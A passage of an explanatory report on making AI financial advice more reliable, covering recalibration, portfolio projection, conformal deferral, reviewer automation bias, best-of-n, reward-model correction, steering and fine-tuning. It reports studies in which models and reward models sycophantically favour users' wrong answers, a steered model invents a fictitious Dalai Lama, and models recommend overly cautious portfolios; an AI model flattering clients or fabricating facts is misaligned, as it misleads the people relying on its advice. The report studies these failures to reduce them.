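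Better ordering requires information that the single number doesn't contain. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to revise forecasts after reading related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, which improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning. In the code-revision tests, the probability of the least likely token in an answer was a better starting point than the average over all tokens. This may carry over to advice, since one wrong figure can spoil a tax answer much as one wrong token can spoil a program. However, a deployer can use this method only if the developer provides token probabilities.

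Stretching also worsens forecasts on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose a model overlooks a rule and gives a 20% chance that a withdrawal will trigger a tax charge, when the charge is certain. With a = 1.73 and b = 0, the client sees 8%. A positive b would raise this figure, but it would also raise every other forecast. Adjusting the model's probabilities cannot supply the missing rule.

A bad coefficient can cost clients a lot while hardly affecting the Brier score. In the earlier pension transfer example, a mistake costs £10,000, a correct answer saves £100 and a check costs £150, so the service should answer only when confidence is above 97.5%. If the model states 90% confidence in answers that are right 93% of the time, it is slightly underconfident, but the service correctly recommends a check. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 raises the stated 90% to 97.8%, so the service answers instead,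 and the average loss rises from £150 to £607. The Brier score on these questions rises by only about 0.001. Before using a correction, a deployer should therefore compare corrected confidence with outcomes in a narrow range around the threshold, where an error of a few percentage points can change whether the client gets an answer or a check.

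## Repairing recommendations and withholding answers

Recalibration changes only the confidence figure attached to an answer. A deployer can also change or withhold the answer itself before the client reads it. If a recommendation consists of numbers, such as portfolio weights, software can adjust them to fit the client's limits. If an answer is too likely to be wrong, the service can withhold it and pass the case to a person, which is called deferral.

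### Moving a portfolio back within the client's limits

Suppose a client should hold at most 60% in shares, but the model recommends 80% shares and 20% bonds, or (0.8, 0.2). Projection replaces this recommendation with the nearest portfolio that obeys the limit. Because the weights must add up to 1, that portfolio is (0.6, 0.4). The Euclidean distance between the two is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28.

*BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja et al., 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, tested projection with more funds and limits. A model proposes weights for 16 exchange-traded funds in a fixed format, and code checks them against the limits for the client's risk profile.

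| Upper limit | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Average fund fee | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| Concentration (sum of squared weights) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Largest single fund | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Largest sector | 30% | 40% | 50% |

If the draft w₀ breaks any limit, an optimiser looks for the portfolio w that obeys them all and minimises

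‖w − w₀‖² + λ · wᵀΣw

The first term is the squared distance from the draft. In the second, Σ is the covariance matrix of the funds' returns, so wᵀΣw is the portfolio's variance. With λ at only 0.002, this term shifts the result slightly towards steadier portfolios. The permitted region is convex, so any blend of two permitted portfolios is also permitted. The problem therefore has a single best solution, which standard software can find.

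The benchmark has 72 scenarios, which combine the three profiles with eight biased instructions and three random seeds. One instruction reads "Strongly prefer VGT (tech tilt)", where VGT is a technology fund. Kukreja and colleagues used 36 scenarios for tuning and 15 for a check, and reported results on the other 21. They ran each with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model in three ways: a direct request, a request to criticise and revise its own draft, and a request for five drafts, from which the software kept the one that broke the limits least.

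Across all models and prompts, 127 of 189 first drafts (67.2%) broke at least one limit. The rate ranged from 47.6% to 85.7% depending on the model and prompt. After projection, no portfolio broke a limit, because the optimiser only accepts portfolios within the limits. The researchers wrote the instructions to provoke breaches, so the breach rates don't estimate how often ordinary clients would get a non-compliant portfolio.

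The median correction was 0.066, equivalent to moving 4.7% of the portfolio from one fund to another. This median includes the 62 drafts that needed no correction, so about three-quarters of the drafts that broke a limit needed a correction of more than 0.066. Every draft for the conservative profile broke a limit, and typical corrections for that profile were roughly 0.220 to 0.462, where 0.462 is equivalent to moving a third of the client's money.

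### Portfolios that comply but don't suit the client

The nearest permitted portfolio isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose the draft is 80% shares, 10% bonds and 10% gold, and the limit on shares is again 60%. Projection gives 60%, 20% and 20%, because splitting the excess equally minimizes the distance. This doubles the client's gold holding, which neither the model nor an adviser recommended.

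Badly chosen limits can also rule out a sensible portfolio, such as a bond-heavy one for a retired client. Only three of the 16 funds in the benchmark hold bonds. If a client puts a share b of her money into them, the lowest possible concentration is b²/3 + (1 − b)²/13, which exceeds the limit of 0.12 once b passes 56%. She therefore has to put at least 44% of her money into shares and gold, whichever model wrote the draft. In one scenario, the model put everything into AGG, a fund that tracks the broad US bond market. The formula counts this as extreme concentration because it treats AGG as a single holding, however many bonds the fund contains.

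Upper limits on risk also don't prevent excessive caution. Most models in the comparison by King's Business School recommended safer portfolios than human advisers did, and a portfolio that is too safe would easily pass the volatility limit. A deployer can add a minimum holding in shares, such as 40%, which keeps the set of allowed portfolios convex, unlike a minimum volatility.

Kukreja and colleagues tested only compliance, so they left out expected returns, taxes and trading costs. A client who already owns funds might have to sell some at a taxable profit to reach the repaired portfolio. Projection also cannot account for a debt or a second pension that the client forgot to mention.

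The deployer also has to generate a new written explanation from the final weights. The model's explanation of the bond draft justified "a 100% allocation to AGG", but the repaired portfolio can hold at most 25% AGG. Kukreja and colleagues suggest telling the user when the limits forced a large change. Sending such cases to a person may be safer, because a large change means that either the draft or the limits are probably wrong for this client.

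### Choosing which questions to answer

Projection works on lists of weights, but most advice takes other forms. In those cases, the service can withhold an answer unless the model's confidence reaches a threshold. The break-even rule gives the right threshold for a single question if the confidence figures are accurate near that threshold. A deployer who also wants to limit errors across the whole service needs test cases. The table shows an invented test of 500 questions, 100 of which the model gets wrong.

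| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers as share of all 500 | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 400 | 48 | 9.6% | 12% |
| 80% | 300 | 24 | 4.8% | 8% |
| 90% | 150 | 6 | 1.2% | 4% |

Raising the threshold removes errors but leaves more questions unanswered. Here, the withheld answers are disproportionately wrong because the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the 300 answers above the 80% threshold would include about 60 errors instead of 24. Platt scaling cannot improve this trade-off because it doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence.

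### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for setting the threshold. The deployer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each question. Here it is 1 if the model answered and was wrong, and 0 if it was right or the service withheld the answer. With n test cases and a limit α, the deployer chooses the lowest threshold for which

(n × observed average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

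With 500 test cases and a 5% limit, the threshold can allow at most 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1)/(500 + 1) is 4.99% and (25 + 1)/(500 + 1) is 5.19%. In the table, the rule selects 80%.

The added 1 allows for the worst result on the next client's question. That question and the 500 test cases form a pool of 501. If each was equally likely to come last, the expected loss on the next question is the average over the pool, which cannot exceed 25/501 at this threshold. The full proof also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any question. The loss used here, "answered and wrong", meets this condition because a higher threshold can only withhold more answers.

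*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of test cases as well as over new questions, so one particular set of 500 may produce a threshold that is too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

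The loss can also reflect what an error costs. If the worst possible mistake costs £10,000, the deployer can divide each client's loss by £10,000. A limit of £50 per question then corresponds to α = 0.005, and losses on the 500 test cases may total up to £15,050, or about £30 per case. The remaining £20 allows for a possible £10,000 mistake on the next question.

### The error rate among answered questions

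A client who receives an answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong. At the 80% threshold in the table, 8% of the answers given are wrong, yet the 5% limit holds because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the service declines to answer. A service could satisfy the rule by answering only 24 of 500 questions and getting all 24 wrong.

The same rule cannot limit the error rate among answered questions, because raising the threshold can increase that rate. If one of ten answers is wrong, withholding a correct one raises the error rate from 10% to about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses that can rise in this way, their rule may miss the limit by almost any amount.

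Angelopoulos (2026) derives a looser guarantee for this case in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. The extra allowance depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when the deployer removes one test case. It should be small when confidence ranks the answers well, and a deployer can estimate it by resampling the test data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a more general bound, with an extra error term proportional to √(log m / n) for m candidate thresholds and n test cases. For 20 thresholds and 500 cases, that expression is about 0.08, which already exceeds a 5% limit.

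### When the clients change

All these guarantees hold only if the test cases resemble future ones. Conformal risk control formally requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the test cases together with the next case would not change the probability of the data. A random sample of last month's questions meets this condition if next month's clients ask the same kinds of questions.

A marketing campaign that brings in more self-employed clients would break this condition. If the model is wrong more often on their questions, the same threshold may result in wrong answers to more than 5% of all questions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that break the condition, but the deployer still has to notice that its clients have changed.

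Even if the mix of clients is stable, the limit on wrong answers applies only to the service as a whole, so one group may receive them at well above the permitted rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group would fix this, provided each group has enough test cases.

### Certified deferral in small models

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) directly certifies the error rate among answered questions. Eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (a school science test) and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions) and stated their confidence as a number. For each model and test, Shen used 200 questions to set the confidence threshold and the rest to check it.

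The certificate uses an exact binomial confidence limit. If the model made k errors in n answers, the upper limit is the highest true error rate at which it would still have a 5% chance of making k or fewer errors. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. The service may answer only if the resulting upper limit is within the permitted error rate. This guarantee is stricter than one that holds only on average, because it holds with 95% probability for the threshold chosen.

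At a permitted error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test earned a certificate.

| Model and test | Error rate with no deferral | Questions answered | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the top two rows, the model was accurate enough before any deferral, and the threshold added little. In the last row, the service would have to withhold more than half of the answers to cut the error rate by a third. The models' confidence ranked their answers poorly, with an AUROC of at most about 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right but had an AUROC of 0.509, and it received no certificate.

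No combination passed at the 10% error limit, partly because the samples were small. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answered all 200 questions could pass with at most eight errors (4%). A service that can tolerate an error rate of only 2.5% would need at least 237 answers above the threshold with no errors, compared with 119 if it had fixed the threshold in advance.

Shen also applied thresholds set on the science test to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, so a threshold set on one kind of question can fail badly on another.

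Shen tested models far smaller than current frontier models, so these results don't show how much a frontier model could safely answer. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark than pension advice. But the certificate works with any model that outputs a confidence figure, so deployers can apply it to their own records.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

A deferred question can go to a larger model before it goes to a person. In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) linked three Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest model receives each question first. Depending on the estimated chance that its answer is right, the system accepts the answer, passes the question to the next model or declines to answer. The chain matched the largest model's performance for less than $3 per million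 tokens instead of $5.

Zellinger and Thomson report that the chain cut the largest model's error rate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 30% when it could decline 20% of questions. Their formula divides wrong answers by all questions, including declined ones. If the 30% figure uses that formula, declining 20% of questions at random would have cut the error rate by 20%, and the error rate among answered questions fell by only 12.5%.

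The same questions also tended to be hard for all three models. A larger model is therefore not an independent check on a smaller one, and questions that no model in the chain can handle still have to go to a person.

### The price of a human check

At the 80% threshold in the invented test, the service defers 200 of the 500 questions. The model was right on 124 of these and wrong on 76. Checking all 200 at £150 each costs £30,000, or about £395 for each wrong answer among them. If each check takes an hour, the review also takes 200 hours of advisers' time.

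Delays also hurt clients. Someone with a tax deadline on Friday gains little from a correct answer the following Monday. People with unusual finances will probably wait most often, because the model is less likely to be confident about their cases. If the wait is too long, clients may put the same question to a chatbot with no confidence threshold. A deferral message should therefore at least include any deadline and any irreversible step to avoid in the meantime.

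### Reviewers who approve too readily

The benefit of deferral also depends on whether reviewers catch the errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

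Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had simulated the product and made its first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the figures may not apply to real clinics. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing explanations gave no significant protection.

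The fund-choice experiment by Greubel and colleagues offers a comparison from finance, although its participants were not professional reviewers. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that about 64% of them chose the better fund without advice, 87% when the chatbot recommended it, and 34% when the chatbot recommended the worse one. On these figures, people do better with the chatbot than without it only if the chatbot is right more than 57% of the time:

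0.87q + 0.34(1 − q) > 0.64, so q > 0.57

Deferral selects the cases on which the model is most likely to be wrong. In the invented test, the model was right on 62% of the deferred questions, so reviewers like these participants would choose correctly 67% of the time if they saw its answer and 64% if they didn't. If the model were right on only half of those questions, seeing its answers would make the reviewers less accurate. Real advisers may be better at resisting bad suggestions, but this risk is a good reason to have them form their own view before they see the model's answer.

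Replacing the person with another model can produce the opposite error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models reviewing compliance work. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to confidently reject correct work, though they did not make the models miss more errors. In an advisory service, this would increase the number of sound answers sent to human advisers and lengthen the queue.

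A deployer can measure how its reviewers behave. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then looking for cases where the decision changed from correct to incorrect. The same record would work for pension advice. The deployer can also slip answers with known errors into the review queue, without releasing them to clients, and count how many the reviewers approve.

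Suppose this test shows that reviewers catch 60% of errors. About 30 of the 76 wrong deferred answers would still reach clients, along with the 24 that the service released automatically. Clients would then receive wrong answers to about 11% of all questions, even though the threshold met its 5% limit, because that limit covers only unreviewed answers.

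## Reranking, steering and fine-tuning the model

Withholding a doubtful answer helps only if a person can supply a better one in time. Sometimes the model could have given a better answer itself, so a deployer can also try to make good answers more likely. A deployer that sees only the model's text can choose among several answers, while one with access to the weights can also alter the model's calculations as it writes, or retrain it.

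### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n sampling, the deployer's software asks the model the same question n times, scores every answer, and sends the client the highest-scoring one. The scorer can be a reward model, a language model with a rubric, or ordinary code that recalculates the tax. It can also count costs that the developer's training ignored. For the pension transfer, a scorer that estimates the client's gain in pounds would score the advice to "check first" (£0) above the confident yes (−£405).

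Reranking works only if the model sometimes gives a good answer. If it is right 20% of the time, at least one of eight independent answers will be right 83% of the time. If it has never seen the current tax rule, all eight will probably be wrong.

There is a limit to how far best-of-n can move the answers from the model's usual ones. If π is the model's own distribution of answers and π_n is the distribution of winning answers, then

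KL(π_n ‖ π) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Without ties, selection multiplies that answer's probability by n · u^(n−1), because any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over winning answers. Since log u averages −1/n over these answers, the divergence equals the right-hand side, log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties only make it smaller.

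The bound on divergence grows slowly, from 0.64 for four answers to 3.17 for 64, but a small divergence doesn't guarantee good advice. Suppose 59% of a model's answers are right and 40% contain an obvious mistake, which the scorer scores low. The remaining 1% contain a polished mistake that the scorer rates above everything else.

| Answers sampled | Divergence, at most | Client gets a right answer | Client gets the polished mistake |
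|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 59% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 93.5% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 52.6% | 47.4% |

A few samples remove nearly all the obvious mistakes. After that, extra samples mostly give the model more chances to produce a polished mistake, and with 64 samples the client is worse off than with a single answer. Five samples work best here, giving a right answer 94.1% of the time. The average score doesn't show this because it keeps rising with the number of samples, so the deployer needs experts to mark the winning answers at several sample sizes.

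### Guiding the answer as the model writes it

Best-of-n discards all but one of the answers it pays for. Guided decoding instead applies the score at every token. The software adjusts the model's probability p for each possible next token:

p′(token) ∝ p(token) · exp( v(token) / β )

Here v estimates the score the finished answer would get if it continued with that token, and β sets how strongly the score counts, as it does in the RLHF objective. Suppose the model has written "The withdrawal is" and gives "tax-free" a 70% chance and "partly" a 30% chance. If v is one point higher for "partly" and β is 0.5, the chance of "partly" rises to 76%.

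The deployer needs the token probabilities at every step and control over which token comes next, so it usually has to run the model itself. It also needs a scorer that can judge unfinished answers. A reward model trained on complete answers may penalise "The withdrawal is tax-free" as wrong before the model can add "for the first quarter of your pension". A scorer's biases matter at least as much here as in best-of-n, because they can affect every word.

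### Correcting the scorer

A deployer can download an open reward model and correct some of its biases, even if the adviser is a closed model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a simple correction method on five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking.

Before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the question and answer as a vector h, a list of many numbers. To find the direction linked to hedging, the researchers took pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began "I'm not entirely sure". They subtracted the average vector of the direct answers from that of the hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction p. They then removed that direction from every vector:

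h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, this removes the entire component of h along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced this penalty in every model. Afterwards, they preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, which is what an advisory service would want.

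Length bias could also be corrected, though it didn't always favour long answers. An older model rewarded length, while several newer ones penalised it so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. This may be an overcorrection, since developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length. A deployer that scores tax advice with such a model could discard answers that include necessary deadlines and warnings. Removing the length direction reduced the bias in both cases. The same method reduced position bias, a preference for options in a particular place in a list, in three of the five models.

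The corrections carried over to best-of-n selection. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to school mathematics problems, removing the length direction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length had caused few wrong choices.

The strength α needs tuning for each scorer. Fein and colleagues tested how well a reward model's preference for the label "low", "medium" or "high" confidence on a correct answer predicted whether the model could pick that answer out. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1 but vanished with α = 1.5. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with α = 1, because the direction also contained useful information about confidence.

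The correction did not cleanly remove sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model judged correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction linked to agreement reduced this but had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A preference for the writing style of particular language models was also too closely tied to content for a simple correction. This preference was weak on average, with correlations of about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A deployer that pools answers from two assistants could therefore choose between them partly by style.

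To reduce sycophancy, a deployer could try deleting the client's guess before scoring. This would have fixed every case in the test, because the reward models were right when no guess was included. Deleting guesses is harder with real clients, whose messages mix them with facts that are needed for scoring, such as the size of a second pension.

### Steering the model's internal states

The same arithmetic can change the adviser itself, if the deployer has its weights. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal vectors while it writes, instead of removing one from a scorer's:

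h′ = h + α v

The deployer finds v by comparing the model's average internal state with and without some behaviour. A negative α pushes the model away from that behaviour. The weights don't change, so the deployer can switch the correction off at any time.

Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, applied steering to sycophancy. They wrote 420 questions, each with a principled answer and a sycophantic one, and measured how often a model chose the principled answer. They first tried prompts on 12 models with 75 of the questions, tailoring each prompt to the model's most common type of failure. Three models mostly failed to answer in the required format. Of the other nine, six did worse with the prompt, two stayed the same and one got one more question right. Gemma 2 27B's share of principled answers fell from 93% to 61%.

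They then steered Qwen2.5-7B by taking the difference between its internal states after the right choice and after the wrong one, and adding this direction at layer 20 of 28. Accuracy on 45 new questions rose from 67% to 76%.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that steering works where prompting is brittle, but their results don't support a direct comparison because they tested the two methods on different models and different questions. The gain from steering is also small, since the published percentages imply that failures fell only from 15 to 11. Even if steering fixed four answers and spoiled none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Failures that validated the user's emotions fell from seven to two, but those that avoided disagreement through cautious wording rose from four to seven, and a client might find the second kind harder to notice.

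Beacon's poor results from prompting also conflict with the FIGS tests, where an accuracy prompt cut sycophancy in all eight models. FIGS used newer models and had them write their own replies, whereas Beacon had them choose between two prewritten answers. Written replies are more relevant to an advisory service, but Beacon didn't test steering on them.

Steering has also had limited success in improving models' confidence estimates. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, expected a model that registers ambiguity to be less overconfident. They looked for directions that separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones, using 907 pairs of sentences, and steered seven models with the directions they extracted. In one pair, the ambiguous sentence is "John and Anna are married", which could mean that they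 are married to each other or to other people, and the other sentence makes one meaning explicit.

Steering improved calibration only sporadically. On open-ended questions, it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error from 0.543 to 0.458, but the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers also fell, from 0.554 to 0.504. In six of the seven models, steering no longer made the confidence figures more useful for decisions once the researchers had recalibrated those figures with standard methods.

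Steering a model towards ambiguity can make it invent facts. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, one steered model still chose the right year, 1935, and lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5. But to explain the lower confidence, it invented a 15th Dalai Lama with a name and a birth year. In an advisory service, a similar push towards caution could produce a fictitious tax rule.

Nikas and colleagues had more success when they used the ambiguity directions to guide fine-tuning, penalising changes to the model's internal states outside those directions. This cut Llama's calibration error to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions cut it to 0.127, so most of the improvement came from the training rather than the directions.

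### Fine-tuning against extrapolation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Nikas and colleagues also used, makes fine-tuning cheap. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together have 160,000, or 0.64% as many. B starts at zero, so training starts from the model's original behaviour.

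Gao and colleagues used LoRA to correct extrapolation in Qwen3-32B after prompts had only reduced it. In their first experiment, they gave the model 40 values of an artificial series and had it forecast the next two. Each value was ρ times the previous one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast is always zero when ρ is 0, because past values are useless, and the latest value when ρ is 1.

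The measure of overreaction compares two forecasts of the same value, made before and after the model received one more observation. The coefficient b relates the second forecast's error to the size of the revision. For the original model, b was −0.456 when the series had no persistence (ρ = 0), so an upward revision of 10 points overshot by about 4.6 points on average. The overshoot shrank steadily as persistence increased, and b was −0.260 when ρ was 1. Human forecasters show the same pattern.

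The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples with the mathematically best forecast as the target. On new series, b fell to −0.073 at ρ = 0 and −0.027 at ρ = 1, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero at any of the six values of ρ tested.

Gao and colleagues don't report errors for the next-period forecasts, but for ρ = 0 we can estimate them from the spread of the forecasts. The next shock is independent of anything the model has seen, so the expected squared error is the variance of the shock, 20², plus the average squared forecast. The original model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.89, so its typical error was √(400 + 357) = 27.5. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation was 3.99 and the typical error fell to about 20.4, close to the minimum of 20.

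The forecasts two periods ahead were less successful. They should also have been zero when ρ was 0, but they averaged 6.0 after fine-tuning, up from 3.0 before. Noise in these forecasts pulls b towards zero because it makes the revisions larger without increasing the final errors, so the improvement in b overstates how well the model learned the task as a whole.

### Stock returns, where nobody knows the best forecast

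The second experiment used monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500. The model received 12 months of a company's returns, without names or dates, and forecast the next month's return. Because nobody knows the true expected return, the training target was the share's actual return. Gao and colleagues trained the model on data from 2001–2011, used 2012–2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2016–2024.

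The original model gave last month's return a weight of +0.394, so an extra 10 percentage points in a share's return last month raised next month's forecast by almost 4 points, all else equal. A prompt that explained extrapolation bias and warned against it lowered the weight to +0.234. Fine-tuning changed it to −0.120, so the model then forecast a partial reversal.

Returns also reversed in the test period, but less strongly. The weight that best fitted actual returns was −0.048, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to just above zero. The fine-tuned model's weight was much closer to this than the original's, but too negative. The negative weight is therefore partly a correction and partly a pattern from 2001–2011 that was later weaker or possibly absent. If returns started to persist from one month to the next, the fine-tuned model would be wrong in the opposite direction.

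The forecasts became slightly more informative. Before fine-tuning, shares with higher forecasts later earned lower returns. Afterwards, a forecast 1 percentage point higher was associated with a return 0.136 percentage points higher. But the forecasts still explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns, after allowing for differences between companies and months.

Fine-tuning also made the forecasts far too optimistic. Actual returns and the original model's forecasts both averaged 1.1% a month, but the fine-tuned model's forecasts averaged 2.9%, which compounds to 41% a year instead of 14%. A client who planned her retirement around such a forecast would save much too little, even though the model no longer extrapolated.

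The published averages and spreads imply that the typical error fell from about 10.1 to 9.3 percentage points, assuming the link between forecasts and returns was equally weak without those allowances. A constant forecast of 1.1% would have had a typical error of 8.9 points. Subtracting the excess optimism, measured on separate data, would reduce the error, but on these figures the constant forecast would still be more accurate.

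Gao and colleagues say that LoRA preserves the model's general abilities because the original weights stay frozen, but they report no test of those abilities. The added matrices affect how the model processes every input, including questions about debt or tax, so a deployer would have to check the model's answers on other tasks before using it. The deployer also may not need a language model for this task, since ordinary regression can forecast a number from 12 other numbers and a tool can pass the result to the model. Fine-tuning would be more valuable if it also stopped the model from recommending last year's best-performing fund in conversation, but the experiments didn't test this.

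### Training for calibrated confidence

Fine-tuning can also target confidence directly. Yaldiz and colleagues traced the overconfidence that remains after reinforcement learning on checkable answers to how reasoning models choose an answer. When they sampled 64 responses per question, at least 94.6% of responses gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was right. Training therefore had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

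They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different answer. The model switched to that answer in at least 92% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

Their solution treats the final token separately. If the answer is right, training pushes its probability towards 100%. If it is wrong, training pushes all the options towards equal probability. The reasoning receives the usual reward for correct answers. The table shows results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, on two common-sense tests. The researchers trained only on questions like those in the first test.

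| Training | Accuracy, first test | Calibration error, first test | Accuracy, second test | Calibration error, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| Calibration-aware version | 82.4% | 0.106 | 95.6% | 0.018 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |

The new method kept most of the accuracy, though the middle-sized model lost 2.7 percentage points on the first test. These figures may somewhat overstate the accuracy of every method, because the researchers used performance on the test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

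Recalibrating the models after training reduced the error further. Yaldiz and colleagues applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to models of three sizes on two content-moderation tests. Calibration-aware training followed by isotonic regression had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons. For the smallest model, on the kind of data used to fit the correction, the error was 0.122 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.048 with isotonic regression added, and 0.034 with both calibration-aware training and isotonic regression. Most of that improvement did not require retraining. On the second test, which was not used to fit the correction, calibration-aware training made a bigger difference, cutting the error after isotonic regression from 0.128 to 0.072.

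The method needs questions with a fixed set of possible answers, one of which is known to be correct. A deployer could use it for "Does this withdrawal trigger a tax charge?", but not for a complete retirement plan.

### What each method needs and what it risks

| Method | Access and data | What it can improve | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Text, plus a scorer | Choice among answers the model already gives | More samples find more of the scorer's mistakes |
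| Guided decoding | Token probabilities and control of each token | The same, without writing n full answers | Poor scores for unfinished answers |
| Linear correction of the scorer | The scorer's weights and paired examples | Length, hedging and position bias | Removing useful information with the bias |
| Activation steering | The adviser's weights and paired examples | Possibly some open sycophancy | Invented facts and subtler agreement |
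| Fine-tuning on better forecasts | The adviser's weights and good targets | Extrapolation | New biases, such as excess optimism |
| Calibration-aware training | The adviser's weights and checkable answers | Overconfidence in fixed-choice answers | Some loss of accuracy |

Many of the strongest assistants are closed, so a deployer who needs access to the weights may have to use a weaker model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but steering requires the weights. If a closed model gets 8% of a service's questions wrong and an open one gets 12% wrong, with equally serious errors, fine-tuning has to remove a third of the open model's errors just to match the closed one. Best-of-n with a tax calculator as the scorer might improve the closed model immediately, and the deployer can keep the calculator when the developer replaces the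 model. A steering direction or a LoRA update is specific to one model, so the deployer has to make a new one for each replacement.
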